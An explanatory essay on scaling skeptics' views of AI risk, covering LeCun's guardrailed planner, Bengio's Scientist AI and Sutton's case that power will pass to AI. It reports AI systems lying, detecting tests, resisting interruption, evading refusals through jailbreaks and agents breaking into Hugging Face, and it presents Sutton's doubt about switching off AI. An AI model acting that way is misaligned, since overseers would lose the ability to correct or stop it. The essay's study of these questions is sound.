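# How prominent skeptics of language-model scaling view the risks of AI

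## What these researchers doubt about language models, and what they still expect

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT and its competitors grew out of the finding that such models improve, fairly predictably, when their builders add text, computing power and parameters. Many people in the industry expect this approach, with some additions, to produce machines that match and then surpass people at intellectual work. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever expect superhuman AI to come from some other method instead, and they disagree about how much anyone should fear it.

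LeCun, a professor at New York University and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI will stay under control if it can act only by pursuing objectives that its designers set. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. He expects power to pass to AI or to AI-augmented people, and he encourages everyone to think positively about it. Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company with one declared product. He thinks the danger lies in how powerful future systems will be.

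All three have a financial stake in their doubts. LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a lab that drops language models, according to *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI had three billion dollars, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. These stakes may bias their forecasts that competitors will fall short, though LeCun, at least, was making much the same case while he worked for Meta, which builds language models itself.

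### How language models learn

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The network processes text, mostly written by people, and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters, billions of numbers also known as weights, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Language-model scaling means improving a model with more data, computing power and parameters while keeping roughly this method. The prediction error falls along a smooth curve as those quantities grow, so a company knows in advance that spending more will bring some improvement. Sutskever thinks the industry took to scaling so readily because research offers no such guarantee.

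In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, Sutton says his wife sums it up as "if it feels good, do it, remember it, and do it again next time". Companies now apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining. The model works through a problem in perhaps thousands of steps, a grader scores the answer, and the score serves as the training signal for every step.

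Training then stops, and the company releases the model with its weights fixed. Whatever a user tells the model afterwards is added to the text it can use but doesn't change the weights. Continual learning is learning that goes on while a system is in use. People and animals do it all the time, and Sutton complains that the word "continual" should be unnecessary.

A world model is a learned component that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. In symbols,

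$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the present state, $a_t$ the action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ the predicted next state. A system that has such a function can plan: it runs several sequences of actions through $f$, compares the predicted outcomes and carries out the best. Whether language models already contain something of this kind is one of the things in dispute.

### The objections

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, compares the data used to train a language model with the data a four-year-old child has taken in through sight. The model trains on about $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic-nerve fibres each carrying about ten bytes a second, for a total of $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ bytes, about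 fifty times as much. By July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he claimed only that the child has taken in as much data as the biggest models. Both versions count raw bytes, and what a child sees at one moment mostly repeats what it saw the moment before, so the comparison is better evidence that text is a narrow channel than that a child learns fifty times more than a model.

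LeCun says he has worked on training networks on video for almost twenty years and that the direct approach of predicting every pixel fails. Words come from a finite list, so a network can give each one a probability. Video contains details that nobody can predict, such as the texture of an unseen carpet or the face of every person in a hall, and a network that has to predict them learns little of use. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the unpredictable details.

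His other complaint is that language models don't plan. A model spends the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question, whereas a person thinks longer about a hard question and imagines several courses of action before choosing. In 2024 he added an argument from arithmetic. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

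$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer comes out right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. This calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Both assumptions now look doubtful. Models trained by reinforcement learning write out long chains of reasoning, in which they often drop a bad approach and start again, and they can use more tokens, and so more computation, on harder problems. LeCun replied in 2025 that people do most of their thinking in an abstract mental model, not in written words. He made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, the areas where language models have done best.

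Sutton objects to what language models learn from. He defended this view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation in which Patel repeatedly challenged it. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth against which the system could check its beliefs. He also says the models don't adjust when something unexpected happens in use. In his view, language models mimic people who have a model of the world, without acquiring one themselves.

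Patel replied that next-token prediction is exactly guessing and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the token is what the model should say, and gives it no information about how the world will react. Patel then suggested that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problem. Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to computation, and that the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by acting in it.

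Patel and Sutton disagree mainly about whether a pretrained model can be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Patel thinks it can. Sutton's case against it is mostly historical. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge, and he expects systems trained on human text to be beaten in the same way. He concedes that his explanation of the pattern, that researchers get attached to the human-knowledge approach, is speculative. He sounded milder in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), where he said there was no reason in principle for prior knowledge and learning to conflict, and put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he still thinks an agent must learn while in use. He argues that the world contains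 other minds as complex as the agent's own, so no training set or simulator can cover it, and the agent has to learn about the part it encounters as it goes. Sutton and Javed call this the big world hypothesis.

Sutskever accepts that language models score well on tests and asks why they are not more useful. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one. When asked to fix that, it brings back the first. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the public tests, and that the skills then fail to carry over to other work because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares the models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

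Sutskever thinks evolution might explain the human advantage in vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and coding quickly and reliably, and these skills are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but that commercial circumstances prevent him from discussing them, which means outsiders cannot test them.

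His best-known forecast is that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He has since clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He had said nearly as much in the original interview, where he also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever are all called skeptics, but they disagree about reinforcement learning and deep learning. In his 2024 slides, LeCun recommended planning with a world model instead of reinforcement learning, which he would keep only for correcting the system when a plan goes wrong. Sutton makes reinforcement learning the foundation, with a world model as one of its parts. He also calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants them thoroughly reworked, whereas Sutskever, when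 told that a certain quantity may be too hard for a network to learn, called the worry a lack of faith in deep learning.

### When they expect it

Sutskever gave Patel an estimate of "5 to 20" years for a system that can learn as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Counted from November 2025, that means between 2030 and 2045.

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match or surpass people in nearly every domain. In July 2025 he said this might happen within the next decade, but then added that the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path" to human-level intelligence was "no less than five years", possibly ten, and probably more, because the work is almost always harder than researchers expect. Digital Watch's summary of the session gave the estimate as five to ten years for human-level AI itself, which is firmer and earlier than what he said.

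Sutton's statements on timing are harder to reconcile. In March 2025, on winning the Turing Award, he put the chance that someone will create human-like intelligence at one in four by 2030 and at even odds by 2040. Three months later, *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025), a university's account of his lecture in Singapore, reported him as suggesting that super-intelligent agents would take several decades. The gap may come partly from the difference between human-like and superhuman intelligence, and partly from the university's paraphrase. The latest figure comes from a press interview he gave in Shanghai in July 2026. The Chinese text, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), gives 2040 as the median year for general intelligence, perhaps ten years sooner or twenty years later. It presents this as the industry's estimate, so it may not be his own, though it is close to the odds he gave in 2025.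 He has said plainly that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level.

None of these dates is remote. Even the cautious end of Sutskever's range falls within the working lives of people now in their thirties.

### How the doubt stands in late 2026

Later results have weakened some of these doubts. In 2024 LeCun said language models were no good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. The Olympiad gold came the next year, programmers now routinely use coding agents that call on tools, and scores on hard mathematics and programming tests have kept rising. Synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake", has also had some success. Sonya Huang, one of the investors who interviewed him for Sequoia Capital, pointed out that several newer self-driving companies train their systems mostly in simulation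 and then adapt them to real roads. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to repair the simulator each time it departed from reality, and that an agent ought to do this for itself. His point about the labor involved is fair, but he didn't really dispute that the method worked.

Other parts of Sutton's account have held up. The popular assistants still do not change their weights as they talk to people, even if they keep notes about a user. Nobody has shown reliable continual learning at scale either. Neural networks that go on training tend to lose what they knew before, or lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton told his MIT audience in May 2026 that the field had needed a solution for forty years and "we don't have it yet". This supports his account of what language models lack, but it is also, as he admitted, the main reason he can't show a large-scale example of his own design,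 OaK.

The systems these researchers criticize have also changed. Sutskever had heard that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and Sutton said in July 2026 that the arrival of agents was letting the industry return to learning from experience. If a descendant of today's language models reached human level with heavy reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning added, each side could claim to have been right. LeCun has more or less said so already. He thinks people will no longer be able to call whatever reaches human level a language model.

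### Three kinds of risk

People often mean different things by "AI risk", and doubts about language models matter more for some of these risks than for others.

Misuse is the use of AI to cause harm intentionally, such as through fraud, weapons, or government surveillance. It requires only a system good enough for the purpose. Sutton thinks most talk of AI danger is overblown, but he told BetaKit that he would not work on military AI.

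Accidents with deployed systems are harms that nobody intended, such as when someone acts on a model's false statement or an agent with access to a company's files deletes the wrong ones. Sutton thinks people should be afraid of believing what ChatGPT and similar tools tell them, though he blames users' gullibility and not the technology. Poor generalization, which Sutskever emphasizes, makes such accidents more likely because a system that performs well in tests may behave differently in a situation its builders never tried.

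Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It can range from losing control of one system for an afternoon to humanity permanently losing its say over the future or dying out. The system need not be malicious. Sutskever gives the example of a sufficiently powerful system that pursues something sensible, such as care for sentient life, single-mindedly, with results that people might not like. The extreme cases presuppose a system much more capable than today's, perhaps a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Sutskever uses that word a little differently, for a mind that can learn to do any job but need not know how to do any of them when it is released.

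## Yann LeCun: AI that can only pursue the objectives it is given

LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), an interview for Fortune. He is unworried even though he expects machines to surpass people in every domain. His confidence rests partly on his view that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and partly on his proposal for objective-driven AI, in which a system acts only by searching for actions that minimize objectives set by its designers. If the system can act only through this search, then people control it by writing the objectives, and they can write safety into them.

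This confidence doesn't extend to the products now on sale. LeCun calls language models intrinsically unsafe, and he wants to replace them.

### How the design works

The fullest account of this design is still LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He claims little originality for its parts. Control engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1950s, a method now called model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs mainly in learning its world model and some of its cost functions from data.

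To carry a box across a warehouse, a robot built to LeCun's design would first use a perception module to turn its camera images into an estimate of the present state, which keeps what matters for the job (the shelves, the box, the people nearby) and drops the rest. A module called the actor then proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort, and adds up the numbers. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the simulation runs again. Once the total is low enough, the robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes its surroundings and plans again.

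The actor can use gradient descent to improve a plan because every module is a differentiable function. It calculates how the total cost would change if, for example, the robot turned a little more to the left at step three, then adjusts the actions the way training adjusts a network's weights. When the choices are discrete, as in a board game, the actor can use older search methods instead.

LeCun's 2024 Harvard slides separate the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the result is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, which is there for safety and which nobody may alter. For a plan of $T$ steps the search is

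$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $f$ is the world model and $\lambda$ is the weight on the guardrail. The task cost applies to the final state and the guardrail cost to every state on the way, so a plan that ends well still pays for any danger it passes through.

Longer tasks need several levels of planning. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the objective is to minimize the distance to Paris, and the plan is to get to an airport and board a plane. Getting to the airport becomes the objective for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi, and so on down to individual movements. Each level has its own guardrails. In 2022, he described this kind of planning as largely unsolved.

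In the 2022 paper, one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired by the designers and does not change with training. LeCun insists on this to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and he also rules out modification from outside. For a robot, the intrinsic cost would cover things like dangerous heat, excessive force on its body and a low battery. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, Meta AI's summary of the paper, gives the examples of damage to the agent and violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints.

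The other part is the critic, a network that learns to predict the intrinsic cost further ahead. A memory module stores past states and the intrinsic costs that the agent met in them. Training adjusts the critic until its estimate for a stored state comes close to the cost that the agent met some time later. Simulating the world far into the future is slow, and the critic lets the robot simulate ten seconds and still take account of trouble a minute away. According to The Decoder, LeCun defined emotions as the anticipation of outcomes in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, and that is more or less what the critic does.

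Both parts are weighted sums of separate terms, each of which gives the agent one kind of drive:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are the intrinsic terms and the $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are the critic's trainable terms. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. For each task, it sets the subgoals and adjusts perception, the world model and the costs so that the whole system focuses on that task. LeCun leaves open how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

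The configurator matters for safety because it can reduce the weight on a guardrail term without changing the term itself. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He therefore suggested that the configurator change only the weights on the intrinsic terms and make more elaborate adjustments only to the critic, though changing a weight can be enough to change what the robot does.

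### A robot, a person and two routes

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach its goal by two routes. The direct route has a task cost of 1 because it is quick, but a guardrail cost of 5 because it passes too near a person. The detour has a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0.

| Route | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total with weight 1 | Total with weight 0.2 | With a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
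| Direct path | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | excluded |
| Detour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | allowed |

With a guardrail weight of 1, the robot takes the detour because its total is lower than the direct path's (3 against 6). With a weight of 0.2, it takes the direct path (2 against 3). The switch comes at 0.4, where both routes total 3. The guardrail gives the direct path a 5 in every case, but below 0.4 the robot passes too near the person because saving time counts for more.

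A hard constraint instead removes the direct path from the search before any costs are added up, so no weight can bring it back. The robot would take a detour with a task cost of 300 if that were the only other route. If no permitted route exists, the robot has to stop, which is a nuisance in a warehouse and could be dangerous on a motorway.

In 2024 LeCun described guardrails as terms in the objective that the system minimizes, but in a February 2026 post he wrote that the system must abide by guardrail constraints. The word "must" is justified only if guardrails are constraints. If a guardrail is a weighted term, the system will violate it when doing so reduces the other terms enough, though a designer can make the required reduction very large.

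The result also depends on how the robot handles uncertainty. LeCun's world model is supposed to predict several possible futures, since the world is only partly predictable, and he says the planner can use either the average or the worst of them. Suppose the person stands by the direct path only one time in ten. The average guardrail cost is then 0.5, and the direct path costs 1.5 at a weight of 1, so a robot that plans for the average takes the direct path. A robot that plans for the worst case still assigns that path a cost of 6 and takes the detour. Worst-case planning is safer but slower, and someone has to choose which method the robot uses.

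These numbers are all costs of predicted states. If the world model fails to predict that anyone will be there, the direct path has a guardrail cost of 0 and passes every test. This is one reason critics doubt that guardrails would work.

The system can also act without searching. Planning is slow, and because the agent has a single world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore lets it turn plans into habits. After the planner has solved a kind of problem, a separate network learns to go straight from the state to the action the planner would have chosen, so the agent can act without consulting the world model or the cost. He compares this with the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which people use when they drive a familiar road. But a guardrail affects habitual actions only indirectly, through what the planner did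 in the cases the network learned from. So the strongest form of LeCun's claim, that the system can do nothing except fulfill its objectives, applies to the planner, and an agent with habits would need some further check on them.

### Why he calls language models unsafe

LeCun's safety objection to language models follows from his complaint that they don't plan, meaning that no separate step predicts an answer's effects and compares them with an objective. In his 2024 slides, he wrote that such models mimic the behavior in their training data, can't be made reliably factual or non-toxic, and can't be controlled without a major redesign.

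Companies try to make language models safe by fine-tuning them. After pretraining, they train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models, to make it more likely to help with reasonable requests and refuse dangerous ones. This works well enough for hundreds of millions of people to use the products. But fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce everything else the model writes, and no separate part holds the rule "do not help anyone build a bomb". The model refuses because training made refusals likely in similar cases. It may not refuse a request unlike those cases, and users who look for such requests, known as jailbreaks, keep finding them.

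LeCun's alternative is safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". His system applies a guardrail to each plan before carrying it out, whether or not anything similar came up in training. The designers can also read the guardrail and change it without retraining the rest of the system. This is the best part of his case. Safety engineers in other fields prefer a barrier to a well-trained habit for the same reason, and language-model companies have been adding barriers too, such as separate classifiers that screen requests and answers.

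His explanation of why language models are unsafe is weaker. In the February 2026 post he wrote that they are unsafe precisely because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. That description fit better a few years ago. After pretraining, models now go through reinforcement learning that rewards them for completing tasks, and agents built on them pursue a task over hundreds of steps. LeCun told Forlini that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what they were asked to do when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that language models have no objectives.

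LeCun could reply that the reward is used only during training, so nobody can inspect or edit it when the model is in use. This seems right, but it changes his complaint into Yoshua Bengio's worry that a language model may have picked up objectives nobody wrote down.

### The exchange with Bengio about goals

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and has since founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, he argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. LeCun replied in a social media post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces.

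As LeCun summarizes him, Bengio thinks that goals would bias a system in possibly dangerous ways by giving it drives and desires, and that researchers should model AI on an idealized human scientist. LeCun disagrees because he doesn't think any system can do anything useful without an objective. He writes that he agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he recommends giving AI systems goals and designing them so that they can "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them".

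Bengio starts with how AI systems acquire goals. Nobody writes down how a deep-learning system should react in each circumstance. It learns from experience, which he compares to raising a young animal. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported him saying that when you have a cute baby tiger, you don't know whether it will grow into a friendly adult or a dangerous one. He thinks this process has already begun to go wrong, because today's systems have goals that their makers did not put in. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio is disturbed by the systems' unintended drives, their willingness to lie, and their ability to tell when someone is testing them.

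Bengio's remedy is Scientist AI, a program that aims to separate understanding of the world from goals completely. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares such a system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favoring any outcome. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Ideally, the system would give the probability that a statement is true in light of all the evidence, and would have no goals for how people used the answer.

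Bengio also proposes rewriting a language model's training data so that verified facts appear in one syntax and people's claims in another. In ordinary training text, facts, mistakes and lies all have the same form. Under his proposal, a forum post saying that some drug is harmless would be recorded as something a person wrote. After training, a user could ask a question in the factual syntax and get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of what a person would say. He says such a system might withhold knowledge, but its confident answers would deserve trust.

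LeCun and Bengio agree on more than LeCun's post suggests. Both see danger in a machine that imitates the people who wrote its training text. LeCun's design also includes a predictor without goals, the world model, which estimates what would happen if, for example, the robot went left. The preferences are in the cost module. Bengio would build only the predictor, at least at first, while LeCun would connect it to a planner with objectives that people have written.

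The claim that nothing is useful without an objective is too strong. A weather forecast is useful, and so would be a system that could predict which of a hundred drug candidates was most likely to work. LeCun could reply that a forecaster has an objective too, accuracy, but that objective doesn't lead a system to act on the world, and Bengio is worried about objectives that do. LeCun's argument is stronger for machines that have to act. A household robot or an assistant that books travel needs some standard for better and worse to choose among actions. Many companies want to sell such machines, so it is hard to imagine everyone building only systems that predict.

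Bengio partly agrees with LeCun. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented AI without goals as a possible first step toward building safe agents, and proposed using it to monitor agents and act as a guardrail on them. A predictor that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high, serves much the same purpose as LeCun's guardrail. But LeCun would have engineers write the guardrail terms and freeze them, while Bengio would have the system learn what harm looks like and would rely on its honesty.

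Each approach is weak where the other is strong. Bengio's predictor could in principle recognize harms that no engineer thought to list, but it needs a training method that produces knowledge without goals, and nobody has shown one at the scale of today's leading models. LeCun's written guardrails avoid Bengio's worry about goals that emerge on their own, because the intrinsic cost doesn't learn, though the critic in his design does. Even a correctly written goal can lead a capable planner to seek resources or resist interruption while pursuing it, and hard-wiring the goal doesn't prevent this unless the guardrails cover it.

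### Submission, empathy and the safety of aircraft

In August 2025 Hinton, who is much more worried than LeCun about losing control of AI, suggested giving it something like a mother's instincts toward her child, since a mother is a rare case of a more capable being who lets a less capable one guide her. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He would hard-wire submission to humans and empathy as high-level guardrails, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over. He called these the machine equivalent of the instincts and drives that evolution gave animals and people, and added that parental instincts also lead people to care for small, helpless creatures that are not their children.

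The 2022 paper already had a version of empathy. LeCun's list of possible intrinsic terms included drives that would make an agent seek human company, find praise rewarding and find people's pain unpleasant. In the robot example, this means the cost rises when the world model predicts a state in which someone is hurt. This requires a network that can recognize suffering, including kinds that don't show on a face, so the frozen term in the cost would depend on a learned judgment about a person's state.

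Submission is harder to write as a cost function. The simplest version would penalize the system whenever it continues after a person tells it to stop. But people give conflicting orders, and some order harmful things. If a man tells a robot to hit his neighbor, submission favors obeying and empathy favors refusing, so the designers again have to choose the weights that decide which one prevails. LeCun seems to accept that people must make these hard choices. In the debate with Brown, he said that machines would one day have a form of morality, and that its alignment with ours would depend on how humans defined the goals and guardrails.

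When people ask for proof that his approach will work, LeCun compares making AI safe to making jetliners reliable. In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, he says he is not claiming that safety will be easy, just as it was not easy to make jetliners as reliable as they are now. But he calls it extremely premature, and most likely false, to present the problem as unsolvable. Until somebody has a half-credible design, he says, people are "discussing the sex of angels", an old expression for pointless scholarly debate.

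LeCun expects AI to become safe the way aircraft did, without anyone first solving safety in theory. Engineers built planes, investigated the crashes, and made the next planes better. His long timelines support this view, since slow progress would leave time for many rounds of repair while the systems are still weak. People who fear loss of control accept this account of aviation but deny that it applies to AI. After a plane crash, other people can investigate and improve the next plane, but if a system much more capable than people escaped their control, there might be nobody able to fix the next version. The comparison is therefore reassuring about machines up to roughly human ability. Whether it applies to more capable machines depends on whether the serious failures come early, in systems that people can still switch off.

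His point about angels is also out of date. It was fair when nobody knew what a human-level system would look like. But LeCun has published an outline of one, with named modules and equations, and has raised money to build it, so by his own standard it is time to discuss its safety.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company says it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". His 2024 slides list the same aims in almost the same words.

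In March 2026 the company announced $1.03 billion in seed funding, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Its founders had planned in December to raise €500 million, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, which noted that the company had no product or research results. Jeff Bezos's investment firm co-led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture fund also took part. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported that the company planned to release code as open source, and that an early partner was Nabla, a French health-technology firm co-founded by AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun. LeBrun warned that a company starting from fundamental research can't release a product in three months. He predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding.

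The best evidence that the planning half of the design can work comes from LeCun's time at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) reprints the abstract of V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot video. Its builders used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where it had not trained. Given a picture of the desired result, it picked up and placed objects by planning through its world model, as the 2022 paper proposed, with no reward and no training on the particular task. Because the objective was only to match the picture, the experiment provides little evidence about guardrails. Moving objects around a table is also far from the assistants with human-level intelligence that LeCun wants to build.

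In December 2025 LeCun and several engineers who joined AMI published VL-JEPA, which applies the same architecture to images and language. It has 1.6 billion parameters and, according to LeMagIT, roughly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while needing almost three times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT did not find the accuracy itself remarkable. More preprints from LeCun's circle followed in late May 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described them as offering a proof that supports JEPA's training target and evidence that current models remain brittle.

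By September the company still had no product to sell. Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, told a conference that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans publicly, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article. The company had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

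LeCun's latest result appeared on October 29, 2026. He and Randall Balestriero, a longtime collaborator, claim to show that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. An AI influencer announced on X that LeCun had been right. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, was more careful, writing that LeCun "perhaps" has the proof that size does not make quality. If the result holds up, it strengthens his case against language-model scaling. A more accurate world model would also make guardrails more dependable, since they act on its predictions, but it would not change the choice of objectives or the weights on them.

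## Richard Sutton: power will pass to AI, and that can be good

Unlike LeCun, who thinks people can stay in control of AI by writing its objectives, Sutton doesn't expect them to, and he is more interested in how they should feel about losing control. He has talked for more than ten years about "succession", his term for power passing to AI or to augmented people. He gave his reasons most concisely in September 2025, when Patel brought up succession at the end of their conversation about language models.

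### The four steps

Sutton's argument runs as follows:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people have no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

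He called these steps "clear and sure to happen" and the resulting succession "sort of inevitable". Patel said he agreed with all four steps and the conclusion, so instead of testing the steps, they discussed what kind of future people should want.

The argument depends mostly on step four. If the other steps are true, superintelligent machines will exist and nobody will have been able to prevent them, but who runs the world will still depend on whether intelligence brings power.

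Sutton's conclusion covers two quite different outcomes, because he counts augmented humans as well as AI as possible successors. He has included both for some time. In *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), published by Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific advisor, the goal is to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. He doesn't say how much augmentation it takes. A surgeon with an excellent AI assistant is already augmented in a mild sense, and a world run by such people would look like ours with better tools. If that counts, succession is close to certain and not very alarming. The alarming version, in which AI systems hold power and ordinary humans don't, needs more support than the four steps give it.

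Sutton also told Patel that succession could turn out well, less well or badly. He does not claim that it will be good regardless of what people do.

### Why he thinks people should welcome it

His first reason is scientific. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and they would have to find out what intelligence is to build one on purpose. In the slides for his 2015 talk *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton compares understanding intelligence with the discovery of DNA's structure, Darwin's discovery of evolution and the splitting of the atom. He notes that splitting the atom gave people both atomic power and atomic bombs.

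He then asks people to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He calls people, animals and plants replicators, meaning that they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can have a child more intelligent than they are without knowing anything about intelligence. Buildings and machines are designed, so somebody understands them and can change them deliberately, faster than evolution would. AI would be the first designed thing that could itself design, and AI systems might then design other AI systems without replication.

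Sutton counts the rise of designed entities as one of the four great stages of the universe. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and living things now give rise to designed entities. His 2015 slides date the Big Bang to 14 billion years ago, the first replicators to 3.7 billion years ago and computers to 70 years ago, with a question mark beside artificial intelligence. In them he calls the long period dominated by living things the Age of Replicators and the one now beginning the Age of Design. By 2025 he was saying that people's role in this process is to create machines that will themselves design new things, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

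The contrast between replication and design is less sharp than Sutton makes it. His own 2015 slides argue, under the name of meta-design, for writing only general learning algorithms, as "The Bitter Lesson" later did. Engineers who built an agent that way would understand its learning algorithm but might not understand what it had learned, which is roughly a parent's position. So if Sutton's research program succeeds, it may not produce minds that their designers understand and can deliberately adjust, which are supposed to make this stage of the universe new.

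His last reason is that kinship with AI is a choice. People can regard AI systems as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. He finds it strange that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. In an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Landymore summarizes the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

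### How the view developed

Sutton's interest in the subject goes back at least to December 2013, when he gave a talk on the AI singularity and digital immortality. Fishpoint's Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존* reproduces Sutton's own list of talks, which includes it. The 2015 slides come from a conference on the future of AI held in Puerto Rico in January of that year.

He was less certain then that human-level AI would come. One slide asks whether it will inevitably happen if it is possible. His answer begins with "No", because people might destroy themselves first, and ends with "Very probably, say 90%". He has since called it "sure to happen", but his odds for 2030 and 2040 were the same in 2025, after a decade that included AlphaGo and ChatGPT. Perhaps he regards language models as a detour that gave him no reason to change those odds, or perhaps he was attached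 to his earlier numbers.

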